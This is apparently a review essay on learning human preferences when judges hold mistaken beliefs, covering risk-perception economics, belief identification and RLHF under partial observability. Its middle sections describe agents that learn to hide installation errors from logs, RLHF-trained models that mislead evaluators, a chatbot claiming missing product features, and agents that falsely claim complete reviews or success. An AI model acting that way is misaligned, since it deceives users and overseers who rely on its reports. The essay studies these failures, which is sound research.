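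They defend the confidence filter by saying that low confidence on paid survey platforms often means that someone rushed. That may be true, but participants rated their confidence after watching the videos. If the crash video left most preferences unchanged and only made people surer of their cautious answers and less sure of their bold ones, the filter would remove more of the bold answers from that group and make its preferences look more cautious than they were. Analyzing all the answers would help to rule this out.

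A vivid crash may lower someone's opinion of one car and also make crashes in general seem worse, which would be a change in utility. The written answers show that beliefs about the car changed, but they can't rule out other changes. Unlike Shaheen and colleagues, Dandekar and colleagues did not estimate how much of the change in preferences came from the change in belief. The cliff experiment is better evidence that changing beliefs changes preferences. The driving experiment adds that beliefs about the machine itself can matter, not just beliefs about its surroundings.

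People's beliefs about a machine may affect the feedback they give it, so Dandekar and colleagues tested which beliefs produce the best feedback. They used simulated people and a 7-by-7 grid with a goal and two cliffs. To limit the machine, they made it take random actions at a fixed rate that training could not change. The simulated people each assumed some rate of random actions when judging 100 random paths, and the researchers trained the machine on the resulting preferences. The table below shows the machine's average return after training.

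| Assumed rate of random actions | True rate 0 | True rate 0.1 | True rate 0.3 | True rate 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

The assumption is accurate in the cells on the diagonal from top left to bottom right. An accurate assumption gives the best result in three of the four columns. When the machine is clumsy and the simulated person assumes it is perfect, she approves of short paths beside the cliffs, and the trained machine keeps falling over the edge.

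The exception is a true rate of 0.1, where the accurate belief leads to a return of 1.47 and the false belief that the machine never slips leads to 3.11. Results also don't get steadily worse as the belief moves further from the truth. At true rates of 0.3 and 0.5, assuming a rate of 0.1 is worse than assuming 0, although 0.1 is closer to the truth. At a true rate of 0.3, the accurate belief beats the belief that the machine never slips by so little that the confidence intervals overlap.

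This matters for a theorem that Dandekar and colleagues prove about the effect of wrong beliefs. Under simple conditions, including error-free preferences, a mistake of size δ about the value of one action lowers the machine's expected return by at most δ / (1 − γ), where γ is the weight of each step relative to the one before it. If γ is 0.9, the loss is at most ten times δ. But the theorem measures mistakes against an *ideal* belief, defined as one that leads to the best possible machine after training, and Dandekar and colleagues treat this as the accurate belief. The column for 0.1 suggests that the two can differ, so making people's beliefs more accurate will usually, but not always, improve training.

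### When ten cents looks like less than twice five

Both experiments gave people new information, but a distorted sense of quantity can change a choice even when the person knows every relevant number. When people estimate the number of dots in a picture without counting, their errors grow roughly in proportion to the number. Telling 100 dots from 120 is therefore about as hard as telling 10 from 12, and a person's sense of quantity seems to follow ratios instead of differences.

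In *Cognitive Imprecision and Small-Stakes Risk Aversion*, Khaw, Li and Woodford (2021) propose that people often judge sums of money with the same blurred sense of quantity. A person can repeat the amounts back perfectly and will always take $22 over $20. But when she has to decide whether a gamble is worth a certain price, she may go by a rough feeling for the amounts instead of calculating.

Suppose she can have an amount C for certain, or a chance p of a larger amount X. In the model, each amount produces a mental signal, which is the logarithm of the true amount plus a random error with standard deviation ν. She also has some idea of what amounts to expect, and τ is the standard deviation of their logarithms. Because her signals are unreliable, the best estimate of each amount lies somewhere between the signal and what is normal. The weight on the signal is

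w = τ² / (τ² + ν²),

which is less than 1 whenever there is any blur. She takes the gamble if p times her estimate of X is greater than her estimate of C. This happens with probability

P(gamble) = Φ([ln(X/C) − (1/w) × ln(1/p)] / (√2 × ν)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. She is indifferent when X/C = (1/p)^(1/w). For a fair bet, X/C is exactly 1/p. Since w is below 1, she wants better than fair odds.

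Khaw and colleagues apply this to a 1951 experiment by Frederick Mosteller and Philip Nogee, in which people could pay 5 cents for an even chance of winning X. The bet is fair when X is 10 cents. For one participant, values of 0.07 for ν and 0.26 for τ fit well, which makes w about 0.93. The ratio of 10 cents to 5 cents then typically feels like 2^0.93, or about 1.91, so an even chance of 10 cents seems worth a little less than 5 cents. According to the formula, this person accepts the fair bet only about 31% of the time and is indifferent when X is about 10.5 cents, close to the roughly 10.7 cents that Khaw and colleagues read off the curve. When X is 12 cents, the acceptance rate is about 91%.

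The person in the model wants only as much money as possible on average, but an economist who assumed accurate perception would conclude that this person dislikes risk. If the blur doubled and nothing else changed, the indifference point would rise from 10.5 cents to about 12.2, and the person would seem to dislike risk even more.

The usual explanation of risk aversion is that each extra dollar is worth less to someone who already has more. The economist Matthew Rabin showed in 2000 that this explanation works badly for small bets. A few cents make almost no difference to anyone's wealth, so a person with a smooth utility function should accept nearly any small bet with better than fair odds. A utility function curved sharply enough to explain why people refuse small bets would also make them refuse extremely favourable large ones. The blur model avoids this problem because the extra payment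 a person requires is the same percentage at every stake.

To test that prediction, Khaw and colleagues gave 20 students at Columbia University several hundred choices each between a sure amount, from $5.55 to $31.40, and a 58% chance of up to four times as much. They avoided round numbers so that the students wouldn't calculate. If the blur model is right, only the ratio of the two amounts should affect the choices. That was close to true, although responses to the largest sure amount deviated somewhat. The model also fitted the choices much better than models that combined a curved utility function with random errors.

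A good fit is still only indirect evidence about perception, since it comes from the choices the model is meant to explain. Khaw and colleagues therefore also point to studies that measured or changed perception separately. In a 2018 replication of their experiment, Garcia and colleagues found that people whose judgements of number were less precise in another task chose more randomly and avoided more risks. In a 2016 study, Gerhardt and colleagues found that people avoid more risks while their memory is busy with something else. The second study comes closer to changing only perception, although distraction might also make people more cautious for other reasons.

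The model applies best to small bets. Khaw and colleagues cite a 2002 study by Charles Holt and Susan Laury in which people became more averse to risk as real stakes rose to hundreds of dollars. Diminishing utility may explain this, but cognitive noise may also contribute. *Cognitive Imprecision and Stake-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (Khaw, Li and Woodford, 2022) extends the theory to risk attitudes that vary with the stakes. It also explains why the stakes should matter more when people name a price for a lottery than when they choose between two options.

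### Lotteries without the risk

If blurred judgement makes people misprice gambles, they should make similar mistakes about complicated payments that involve no risk. Oprea (2024) tested this in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity* by asking people to value sets of 100 boxes holding different amounts of money. In one set, 90 boxes held $25 each and 10 held nothing. Participants valued each set both as a *lottery*, which paid the contents of one box opened at random, and as a *mirror*, which paid the average of all the boxes. In this example, the mirror paid $22.50 for certain.

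How much a lottery is worth to someone depends on how she feels about risk, so no price is simply wrong. But anyone who wants more money should value this mirror at $22.50, and any other answer is a mistake about what the boxes are worth.

For lotteries, Oprea found the usual *fourfold pattern*. People valued likely gains below their average payout and unlikely gains above it, and did the reverse for losses. Economists often explain this with *prospect theory*, developed by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. Oprea also found *loss aversion*, the tendency to give losses more weight than equal gains.

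Both patterns also appeared in the mirrors. In the main experiment, with 184 people, the fourfold pattern was 97% as strong as in the lotteries and loss aversion was 80% as strong. People who showed the patterns strongly in one task tended to show them strongly in the other, with a correlation of 0.62. Only 14% showed them in lotteries but not in mirrors. Oprea concludes that much of what looks like a taste for or against risk comes from the difficulty of valuing something made of many parts. Using 4 boxes instead of 100 made little difference, so he doesn't think the arithmetic is the main obstacle. He suggests that many people settle for a rough answer to avoid the effort of working out a careful one.

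The patterns were weaker in mirrors when Oprea tested university students and multiplied the incentives by five. The fourfold pattern was 82% as strong in mirrors as in lotteries, and loss aversion was 54% as strong. Oprea claims that people's valuations of lotteries are unlikely to reveal their risk preferences reliably, not that those preferences don't exist.

Banki, Simonsohn and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the data in *Decisions under Risk Are Decisions under Complexity: Comment* and argue that the experiment was confusing. Uri Simonsohn explains the criticism on the blog Data Colada. Before the main task, participants answered multiple-choice questions about how lotteries and mirrors paid, and 75% got at least one wrong. Among the other 25%, the median valuation of mirrors was correct, but the median valuations of lotteries still followed prospect theory. Participants also gave many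 answers that make no sense under any theory. In Oprea's studies, 21% valued a worse prospect above a better one, such as a 10% chance of $25 above a 90% chance of $25, compared with about 3% in earlier experiments.

Confusion can produce what looks like the fourfold pattern. Suppose someone picks prices at random from a list between $0 and $25. She will usually pay too much for a 10% chance of $25, because most prices on the list are above its average value of $2.50. She will usually pay too little for a 90% chance, because most prices are below its average value of $22.50. If she does this for both lotteries and mirrors, she also adds to the correlation between how people price the two.

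In *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, Oprea (2025) responds that the result for participants who made no errors on the questions depends on using the median. Their average valuations of mirrors still differ from the correct values in the direction that prospect theory predicts, and their mistakes in valuing mirrors still correlate with their valuations of lotteries. He adds that the questions were meant to teach the payment rules, and that error rates fell sharply as participants went through them.

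Excluding three quarters of the sample for even one early error seems severe. But Simonsohn's point about random prices could still explain the averages. If a minority of the remaining people answered carelessly, they would pull the average towards the middle of the list and leave the median almost unchanged, which is what the data look like. Such a minority probably existed, since about 12% of the people who made no errors on the questions still valued some worse prospect above a better one.

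Part of the disagreement is about words. Oprea counts careless and approximate answers as responses to complexity, and Simonsohn calls them measurement error. Either way, the price a person states can differ from what she wants to pay because she hasn't worked out what the option is worth to her. They also disagree about how often this happened in the earlier studies that support prospect theory, and Simonsohn argues that an experiment more confusing than those studies can't show how often it did.

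Simple choices between two options would be a better test, because random answers would then push the results towards an even split and couldn't create the fourfold pattern. The existing results conflict. Oprea cites a 2023 experiment by Ferdinand Vieider in which people chose between mirrors almost exactly as they chose between lotteries. Data Colada reports a newer experiment by George Wu in which people took more risks for unlikely gains than for likely ones with lotteries, but not with mirrors.

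## What goes wrong when a model assumes that people saw what really happened?

In the cliff experiment, people who read that the ground was slippery gave more cautious feedback than people who read that it was stable. A developer who fits the standard choice rule to that feedback will wrongly conclude that the two groups want different things. Training an AI system on the result makes the mistake worse, because training favours whatever behaviour scores well, including behaviour that scores well only because the people judging it can't see all of it. Lang and colleagues work out what a system trained this way does.

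### What the system learns

In their model, the agent has access to the full world state, but the human judge sees only the observations o(x) that go with a course of events x, such as the lines of a log. She judges x by the return she expects given her beliefs:

G_obs(x) = Σ B(x′|o(x)) × G(x′), summed over the courses of events x′.

Here B(x′|o(x)) is the probability she gives to x′ after seeing o(x). The *observation return* G_obs is how good x looks to her, and it replaces G in the logistic choice rule.

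The developer leaves her beliefs out of the model because he assumes that she saw the events themselves. He fits the standard rule and treats the result as G. With enough comparisons, he recovers G_obs exactly, up to a constant, and more data only makes him more confident that it is G. The analyst of the tenants' choices made this mistake when he assigned 8.4 to a flat that was worth 2.

Next, the developer trains the agent's *policy*, its rule for choosing actions. Let J(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J_obs(π) its average observation return. He wants a high J but trains for a high J_obs. Methods that skip the separate reward model and train directly on the comparisons have the same problem.

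The derivation assumes *deterministic* observations, meaning that the same events always produce the same log, though different events may produce identical logs. If chance affected the log, each choice frequency would mix several logistic curves, and the developer could not calculate the differences in return as simply.

These problems can arise even when the judge's beliefs are as sensible as anyone's. Lang and colleagues call their model of her optimistic, because it assumes she calculates expected returns, which real people don't do.

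### Looking better and being better

A judge can err in two directions. The *overestimation error* of a course of events is how much better it looks than it is, and the *underestimation error* is how much worse it looks:

E⁺(x) = max(0, G_obs(x) − G(x)) and E⁻(x) = max(0, G(x) − G_obs(x)).

Flat A looked worth 8.4 to every tenant who viewed it at midday. If such a flat is noisy at night, it is worth 2 and the overestimation error is 6.4. If it is quiet, it is worth 10 and the underestimation error is 1.6. Suppose four in five flats that are silent at midday are also quiet at night. Then the average overestimation error is 0.2 × 6.4 = 1.28 and the average underestimation error is 0.8 × 1.6 = 1.28, so they cancel out.

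Tenants' errors stop cancelling out once landlords respond to what tenants look for. Suppose tenants who hear no noise at a viewing believe there is a 0.8 probability that the flat is quiet, and that this used to be accurate. If the owners of noisy flats learn to offer viewings only at midday, more of the flats that seem quiet at a viewing will be noisy, and 0.8 will be too high. Training can change an agent's behaviour in the same way while the judge's beliefs stay the same.

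Lang and colleagues define two ways a policy can go wrong relative to a reference policy, using the averages Ē⁺ and Ē⁻ of the two errors. A policy shows *deceptive inflation* if its Ē⁺ and J_obs are both higher, so that the judge overestimates it more and it looks better. It shows *overjustification* if its Ē⁻ and J are both lower, so that the judge underestimates it less but it does worse by the judge's own standards. Their example of overjustification is a PhD student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an adviser proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

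"Deceptive" implies no intention here. The definition refers only to the size of the judge's errors and to how good the policy looks.

Their main result, Theorem 4.5, concerns a policy π_obs that is optimal according to standard RLHF and a truly optimal policy π*. If observations are deterministic, π_obs is not truly optimal, and π* is not optimal according to RLHF, then π_obs must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to π*.

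The proof starts from the fact that at most one of the two errors can be above zero for any course of events, so E⁺(x) − E⁻(x) = G_obs(x) − G(x). Averaging over everything a policy might do gives

Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π) = J_obs(π) − J(π).

By assumption, π_obs looks better than π* and is worse. The gap between J_obs and J is therefore larger for π_obs, which means that

[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

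At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, the judge overestimates π_obs more than π*, and since π_obs also looks better to her, this is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, she underestimates π_obs less than π*, and since π_obs is in fact worse, this is overjustification.

The theorem classifies failures but does not estimate how often they happen or how serious they are. It also assumes unlimited comparisons and perfect training.

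Training also doesn't reward false impressions for their own sake. In another of the paper's examples, the best action looks exactly like a disastrous one, so training settles on a third action, which is the wrong choice even though it is better than it looks. In a further example, the trained policy looks better than it is but is still the best one available.

### How suspicious must the judge be?

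Lang and colleagues' software example illustrates the theorem with numbers. Installing the graphics drivers is worth 1, and the agent can then stop or try to install CUDA. A successful installation adds 10, a failed one subtracts 5, and hiding the failure from the log subtracts a further r.

When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the judge gives probability p_H to a hidden failure, with a return of −4 − r, and probability 1 − p_H to the agent having stopped, with a return of 1. The silence therefore looks to her like

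(1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H × (5 + r).

A successful installation appears in the log either way, so hiding errors only makes a difference when the installation fails. A failure in plain view looks like −4. Logging errors openly therefore wins if −4 is greater than 1 − p_H × (5 + r), which simplifies to

p_H > 5 / (5 + r).

When r is 1, the judge must be more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. This threshold falls if she minds concealment more, reaching 50% when r is 5. It is the same whether failures are rare or common, because the formula doesn't include the chance that the installation succeeds.

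If installation succeeds half the time, r is 1, and the judge is undecided (p_H = 0.5), the policies compare as follows:

| Policy | True average return (J) | How it looks (J_obs) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Install and log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Install and hide errors | 3 | 4.5 |

The best policy logs errors, but standard RLHF selects one that hides them. The judge overestimates the hiding policy by 1.5 on average and judges the logging policy correctly. Lang and colleagues also trained simulated agents on a simulated judge's choices, for many values of p_H and r. The agents switched from hiding to logging exactly where the formula predicts.

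A guess of 50% may have been reasonable before training, when some agents stopped after installing the drivers. After training, the agent always tries to install CUDA and hides its errors, so every log that doesn't mention CUDA conceals a failure, and the right value of p_H is 1. In the model, her belief stays fixed. If she discovered the change and her suspicion rose above 83%, further training would favour open logging again, but she could not discover the change from the log.

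### The cost of too much suspicion

Assuming the worst about every silent log can favor the wrong policy. Suppose installation succeeds only one time in ten, r is still 1, and the judge is 90% sure that silence conceals a failure. The agent should now stop after the drivers, for a return of 1, because trying to install CUDA and logging the errors averages −2.5. But stopping leaves a silent log, and the judge estimates its return at 1 − 0.9 × 6 = −4.4. She estimates that hiding errors averages −2.86, so her suspicion does rule that out. She prefers the open attempt, at −2.5. The agent therefore keeps trying an installation that fails nine times out of ten, because stopping would look like hiding a failure.

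Making the judge less suspicious of silent logs would not help. Whatever the judge believes about them, hiding errors looks better than stopping as long as there is any chance of success, because it leaves the same silent log as stopping when it fails and sometimes produces a visible success. Standard RLHF therefore never selects stopping when the chance of success is below one third, even though stopping is the best policy in that range.

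A second example isolates the problem of needless reporting. The agent has installed the programming language Python and can add a package called NumPy. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation doesn't appear in the log. A verbose setting also logs successes, but the judge would prefer not to read the long log it produces. Relative to stopping after Python, a success has a return of 5 with the default setting and 5 − r with the verbose setting, where r is the penalty for the long log. A failure has a return of −1.

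Now silence can be good news. If the judge gives probability p_D to a quiet success, a silent log looks like 5 × p_D. The verbose setting leaves her in no doubt, so with a chance p of success it looks like what it is worth, p × (5 − r) − (1 − p), or p × (6 − r) − 1. It therefore looks better than stopping if

p_D < (p × (6 − r) − 1) / 5.

When p is 0.5 and r is 1, the threshold is 0.3. The table shows how the policies look to a distrustful judge and to a trusting one.

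| Policy | True average return | How it looks if p_D is 0.1 | How it looks if p_D is 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Install quietly | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install verbosely | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The distrustful judge gets long logs she doesn't want, while the trusting judge doesn't get NumPy, because the agent can get her approval for a silent log without risking a visible failure. Neither gets the quiet installation, and no intermediate level of trust would change that, because a quiet installation looks the same as stopping if it succeeds and shows an error if it fails.

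In the trusting case, an agent that stops after Python meets both definitions. It is deceptively inflating its performance, as one would expect, but it also counts as overjustifying, because the average underestimation error falls from 0.25 to 0 and the true return falls too. The second label is odd for an agent that did nothing and reported nothing, so the definition of overjustifying covers more than needless reporting.

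If the developer knew the judge's beliefs, he could avoid some of these failures by including those beliefs in his model. This would be enough to recover the true returns in the NumPy example, but not in the CUDA example.

### Early evidence from trained systems

The first well-known case appears in OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which describes training agents on human comparisons of short video clips. One simulated robot was supposed to grasp an object, but it learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, which only made it look like a grasp. The evaluators could not judge depth from a flat picture. The researchers solved this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made the distances visible.

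In Lang and colleagues' model, the observations depend only on what happened, but a language model also writes much of what the judge reads. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared models before and after RLHF on two tasks with known right answers. In one, a model answered a question about a long story and argued for its answer. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to decide whether the answer was right. In the other, ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to check a program and could run their own tests on it.

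In the table, the false positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that evaluators accepted, measured on questions that the models got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and training signal | Change in approval | False positive rate | Evaluators' error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% to 70.2% | 40.8% to 48.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% to 65.1% | 42.9% to 58.5% |
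| Programming, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% to 47.9% | 31.3% to 45.7% |

Correctness hardly changed. Each question had two possible answers, so an error rate of 58.5% is worse than chance. The evaluators spent as much time on the trained models' outputs as on the others, so they weren't getting lazy.

These results are widely cited as evidence that ordinary RLHF teaches models to mislead people. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that interpretation in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reward model in the question-answering task never received the story, so it could reward only how convincing an argument sounded. The model being trained saw the story cut so short that about 87% of the questions were unanswerable. It therefore could not learn to answer correctly and could improve its score only by becoming more persuasive.

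Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with a newer model and the full stories, using the general reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the reward rising while accuracy fell. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed close to chance but that pattern didn't return, so the missing text alone can't explain it. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators.

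In a statement included in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, Wen and colleagues reply that they withheld the story on purpose, to represent judges who have no time to check long texts. The experiment therefore fairly illustrates Lang and colleagues' model, with a judge who sees almost nothing, but it is poor evidence about ordinary RLHF, where developers would normally give the reward model the material it needs.

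The programming result holds up better. Training there rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests, and this signal correlated with human evaluators' judgments nearly as well as those judgments correlated with each other (0.59 compared with 0.63). About a third of the problem descriptions were cut short, but Chandna and colleagues would be somewhat surprised if that accounted for most of the effect. They also accept the general claim that training on human feedback creates incentives to mislead, and they think this has already happened in commercial systems that developers optimised for users' ratings.

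### Advice that people rate too early

Users often rate advice before they know how it turned out. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained a small chatbot to advise shoppers who couldn't see the products' features. A larger language model played the shoppers and rated the service. The researchers also scored each outcome by its real value to the shopper. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying a product that lacked a required feature scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored a fraction, which was higher the closer the price was to that of the cheapest suitable product.

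When the shoppers gave their ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose steadily during training, but the true value of their purchases fell until it was negative on average, which means they would have been better off buying nothing. The trained chatbot assured shoppers that products had features that were actually missing.

The researchers then let the shoppers see a simulated outcome of the purchase before rating it. With these ratings, satisfaction and true value rose together. The chatbot, the shoppers and the questions were the same, so the comparison isolates the effect of what the shoppers knew when they gave their ratings. The 2024 experiments did not isolate this effect. The shoppers used in training were simulated, which is a weakness, but Liang and colleagues report that the method also improved both satisfaction and true value in a study with human participants.

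### People who can't check everything

Several recent experiments measured how well human judges do when they can rely only on a system's words. None of them trained a model on the judgements, so they are evidence about how large the judges' errors are, but not about how training on those errors affects a model.

In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), ten volunteers read 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged from the text alone whether an AI system had really followed instructions about how to work. Their agreement was barely above chance, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.130, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The majority vote identified none of the 15 compliant responses. The task was deliberately hard, and ten people is a small panel. Still, the volunteers were in the same position as the distrustful judge in the NumPy example, who gives an agent no credit for following instructions unless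 it also supplies proof.

Errors in the other direction are easy to produce. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes an experiment in which half of an AI system's answers were wrong and participants had a stake in spotting them. The experiment measured *false trust*, the share of a participant's accepted answers that were wrong. Someone accepting answers at random would score about 50%. Explanations that gave only arguments for the answer led to very high false trust, and those that gave arguments for and against it led to the least.

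More persuasive answers can also be less accurate when nobody is rating them. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) compared eight prompting strategies for making a chatbot change people's political opinions. The most effective was to tell it to concentrate on facts and evidence. In one of the studies, 56% of the claims OpenAI's GPT-4.5 made with that instruction were accurate, compared with 70% without it. Rewarding the chatbot for persuasiveness would therefore have favored the less accurate version.

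### Agents that report on their own work

Situations much like the software example now occur in everyday use, because people often rely on an AI agent's final report to find out what it did. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Fable 5 and versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files. They then compared each report with a record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as covered if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

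Even by this lenient standard, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 52.8% of those incomplete runs the agent explicitly claimed a full review, and in another 27.5% it didn't mention the gap. In total, 80.4% of the reports on incomplete runs were misleading, ranging from 59% to 96% across models. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed deliberately planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

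A person reading such a report is in the same position as the judge with the silent log. But Smyth and colleagues did not test whether readers believed the reports, or whether training on human approval had caused the reports. They mention other work from 2026 suggesting that reinforcement learning makes models more sensitive to what they believe graders reward. That would fit Lang and colleagues' account but would not confirm it.

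The problem remains when another AI model replaces the human judge. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines agents doing tasks in simulated personal apps, where a database shows whether they succeeded. Among agents that explicitly announce when they have finished, 75.8% of failures came with a claim of success. AI judges that read the transcripts often missed these failures because they relied on the same confident language that made the claims misleading. With the same amount of human checking, simple statistical classifiers found four to eight times as many of these failures as the best AI judge.

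Outside the laboratory, the evidence comes mostly from complaints. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) sorts problems that users described online, and 679 of the reports, or 10.3%, concern an agent that gave a false account of what it had done. In one case, a user discovered only later that one of 15 files had never been properly updated, although the agent had reported that it was. The 10.3% is a share of complaints, not tasks, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. It also leaves out users who believed a false report and never found out.

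## Can a model tell what a person believes from what she wants?

A developer who knew what the judge believed about silent logs could correct for some of her errors. Her beliefs are hard to work out from the choices he has already collected, because those choices depend as much on her wants. Perceived value multiplies the two together, and he can tell from a choice only which option has the larger total. In an example from De Font-Reaulx (2025), *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, Ben takes a can of anchovies from a shop shelf. He may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and believe that the can contains it.

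### Probabilities from bets

Decision theorists have a classic method for separating what a person believes from what she wants. Frank Ramsey, in work published in 1931, and Leonard Savage, in 1954, set out to derive both her probabilities and her utilities from her choices alone.

Ramsey started from an event that the person considers as likely as not. Suppose an analyst offers the tenant a good prize if a coin lands heads and a poor one if it lands tails. If she doesn't care whether the prizes are swapped, she gives heads a probability of one half. The analyst can then use the coin in lotteries to measure her utilities, and use those utilities to measure her other probabilities. For example, if she is indifferent between an outcome worth 8.4 and a bet that gives her an outcome worth 10 if flat A is quiet and 2 if it is noisy, her probability that flat A is quiet must be (8.4 − 2) / (10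 − 2) = 0.8.

Savage first derived a person's probabilities from her choices. In his theory, an option assigns an outcome to each possible state, and if a person would rather stake a prize on one event than on another, she considers the first more likely. He proved that if her choices among options are consistent in certain ways, she chooses as if she were maximising perceived value using one particular set of probabilities.

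Both methods assume that a prize is worth the same to her whether or not the event happens, which economists call *state-independent utility*. If that assumption is false, they can get her beliefs wrong. Suppose someone offers the tenant £100 and lets her choose between receiving it if flat A is quiet and receiving it if flat A is noisy. She thinks there is an 80% chance that it is quiet. But if it is noisy, she would need the money for nights in a hotel, so it would be worth five times as much to her. She bets on noise because 0.2 × 5 is more than 0.8 × 1, and an analyst who follows Savage's rule wrongly concludes that she thinks noise is more likely.

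### One set of choices, two sets of beliefs

Suppose two analysts try to explain why the tenant preferred flat A, and both allow an outcome's value to depend on the state. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the state in which flat A is quiet at night, and the second is for the state in which it is noisy.

| | Belief | Utility of flat A | Utility of flat B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First analyst | 0.8, 0.2 | 10, 2 | 7, 7 |
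| Second analyst | 0.5, 0.5 | 16, 0.8 | 11.2, 2.8 |

Both calculate a perceived value of 8.4 for flat A and 7 for flat B. The second analyst has multiplied every utility in the quiet state by 0.8/0.5 and every utility in the noisy state by 0.2/0.5, which exactly cancels the change in the probabilities. In general, if beliefs B and utilities u explain a person's choices, then so do any other beliefs B′ that rule out none of the same states, together with the utilities

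u′(a, s) = u(a, s) × B(s) / B′(s),

where a is the option and s the state. Each product B′(s) × u′(a, s) equals B(s) × u(a, s), so every option keeps its perceived value. However many choices the analysts observe, they will never find one that favours either explanation.

News doesn't help either, as long as the analysts agree on how likely the news was in each state. The first analyst predicts that the tenant will switch to flat B when her probability of quiet falls from 0.8 to below 0.625, and the second predicts that she will switch when it falls from 0.5 to below 0.29. By Bayes' rule, both drops require equally strong evidence, so the analysts expect her to switch after the same news.

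The difference matters when somebody with better information acts on her behalf. Suppose a letting agent knows that 60% of flats like flat A are quiet at night. With the first analyst's utilities, flat A is worth 6.8 and flat B is worth 7, so the agent should get her flat B. With the second analyst's utilities, flat A is worth 9.92 and flat B is worth 7.84, so the agent should get her flat A. An adviser who is wrong about which parts of her choices come from her beliefs and which from her wants can therefore predict everything she does and still give her bad advice.

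Most people would side with the first analyst. Flat B sounds the same whatever happens in flat A, and it is hard to see why quiet in a flat she doesn't live in should make her own home four times as valuable. That is a good reason, but it comes from knowing what tenants usually care about, not from her choices.

### A bet on a husband's recovery

*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) adapts an example from letters between Savage and the economist Robert Aumann in which state-independent utility is much less plausible. A man is completely paralysed, and nobody knows whether he will recover within a year. His wife would value extra money far more if he recovered, because they could spend it together. She is indifferent between buying and not buying an insurance policy that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed.

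If money were worth the same to her in both cases, she would be indifferent only if she gave him a 90% chance of recovery, since 0.9 × $10,000 equals 0.1 × $90,000. But she would also be indifferent if she gave him a 10% chance and money were worth 81 times as much to her if he recovered as if he didn't. Savage conceded that the problem was serious and said he would live with it until something better came along.

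Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, reports that some early theorists considered state-independent utility a convenient and harmless convention, because every version of the model predicts the same choices between bets. Tsakas replies that people often want to know beliefs for reasons other than predicting choices. An investor who asks a property expert about future house prices, for example, wants to use the expert's belief in her own decision and doesn't care whether the expert will buy a house.

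His solution is to ask the wife about something she has no stake in, which he calls a *proxy*. For example, her husband might be in a trial of a promising drug. She knows he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. The analyst asks her how likely he is to have got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't. Once his health is settled, she doesn't care which pill he took, so her bets on the pill reveal her beliefs in the ordinary way. Suppose she answers 0.8 and 0.4.

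Let r be the probability of recovery she assigns without knowing which pill he took. Her answers have to average to the 50% she was told, so 0.8r + 0.4(1 − r) = 0.5, which gives r = 0.25. The probability that he took the placebo and recovers is then 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05. Since he had a 50% chance of getting the placebo, she must give him a 0.05/0.5 = 10% chance of recovery if he took it. A placebo has no effect, so she would also have given him a 10% chance without the trial. An analyst who knows this can use the insurance policy to calculate that money is worth 81 times as much to her if her husband recovers as if he doesn't.

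The method still relies on assumptions that choices can't confirm. Once the wife knows her husband's health, she must not care about the pill itself, which would be false if the drug had nasty side effects. She must also accept the announced 50% and regard the placebo as uninformative. Tsakas compares this to instrumental variables in statistics, where a researcher replaces a doubtful assumption with one that is easier to defend. The analyst can often choose among proxies. For example, he could instead tell the wife that a doctor has predicted recovery and that there is a 50% chance the doctor is a charlatan.

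A bigger practical worry is that people may not answer such questions accurately. If the wife had said 0.45 instead of 0.4, her estimated belief would have dropped from 10% to about 6%. Most people also find it harder to reason backwards from a recovery to a pill than to say how likely the recovery is.

### When the person may be choosing badly

Savage and Tsakas both assume that people choose the option with the highest perceived value. But people forget things, plan badly and give in to temptation. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) ask what an observer can learn about a person's wants from her behaviour without assuming anything about how well she pursues them.

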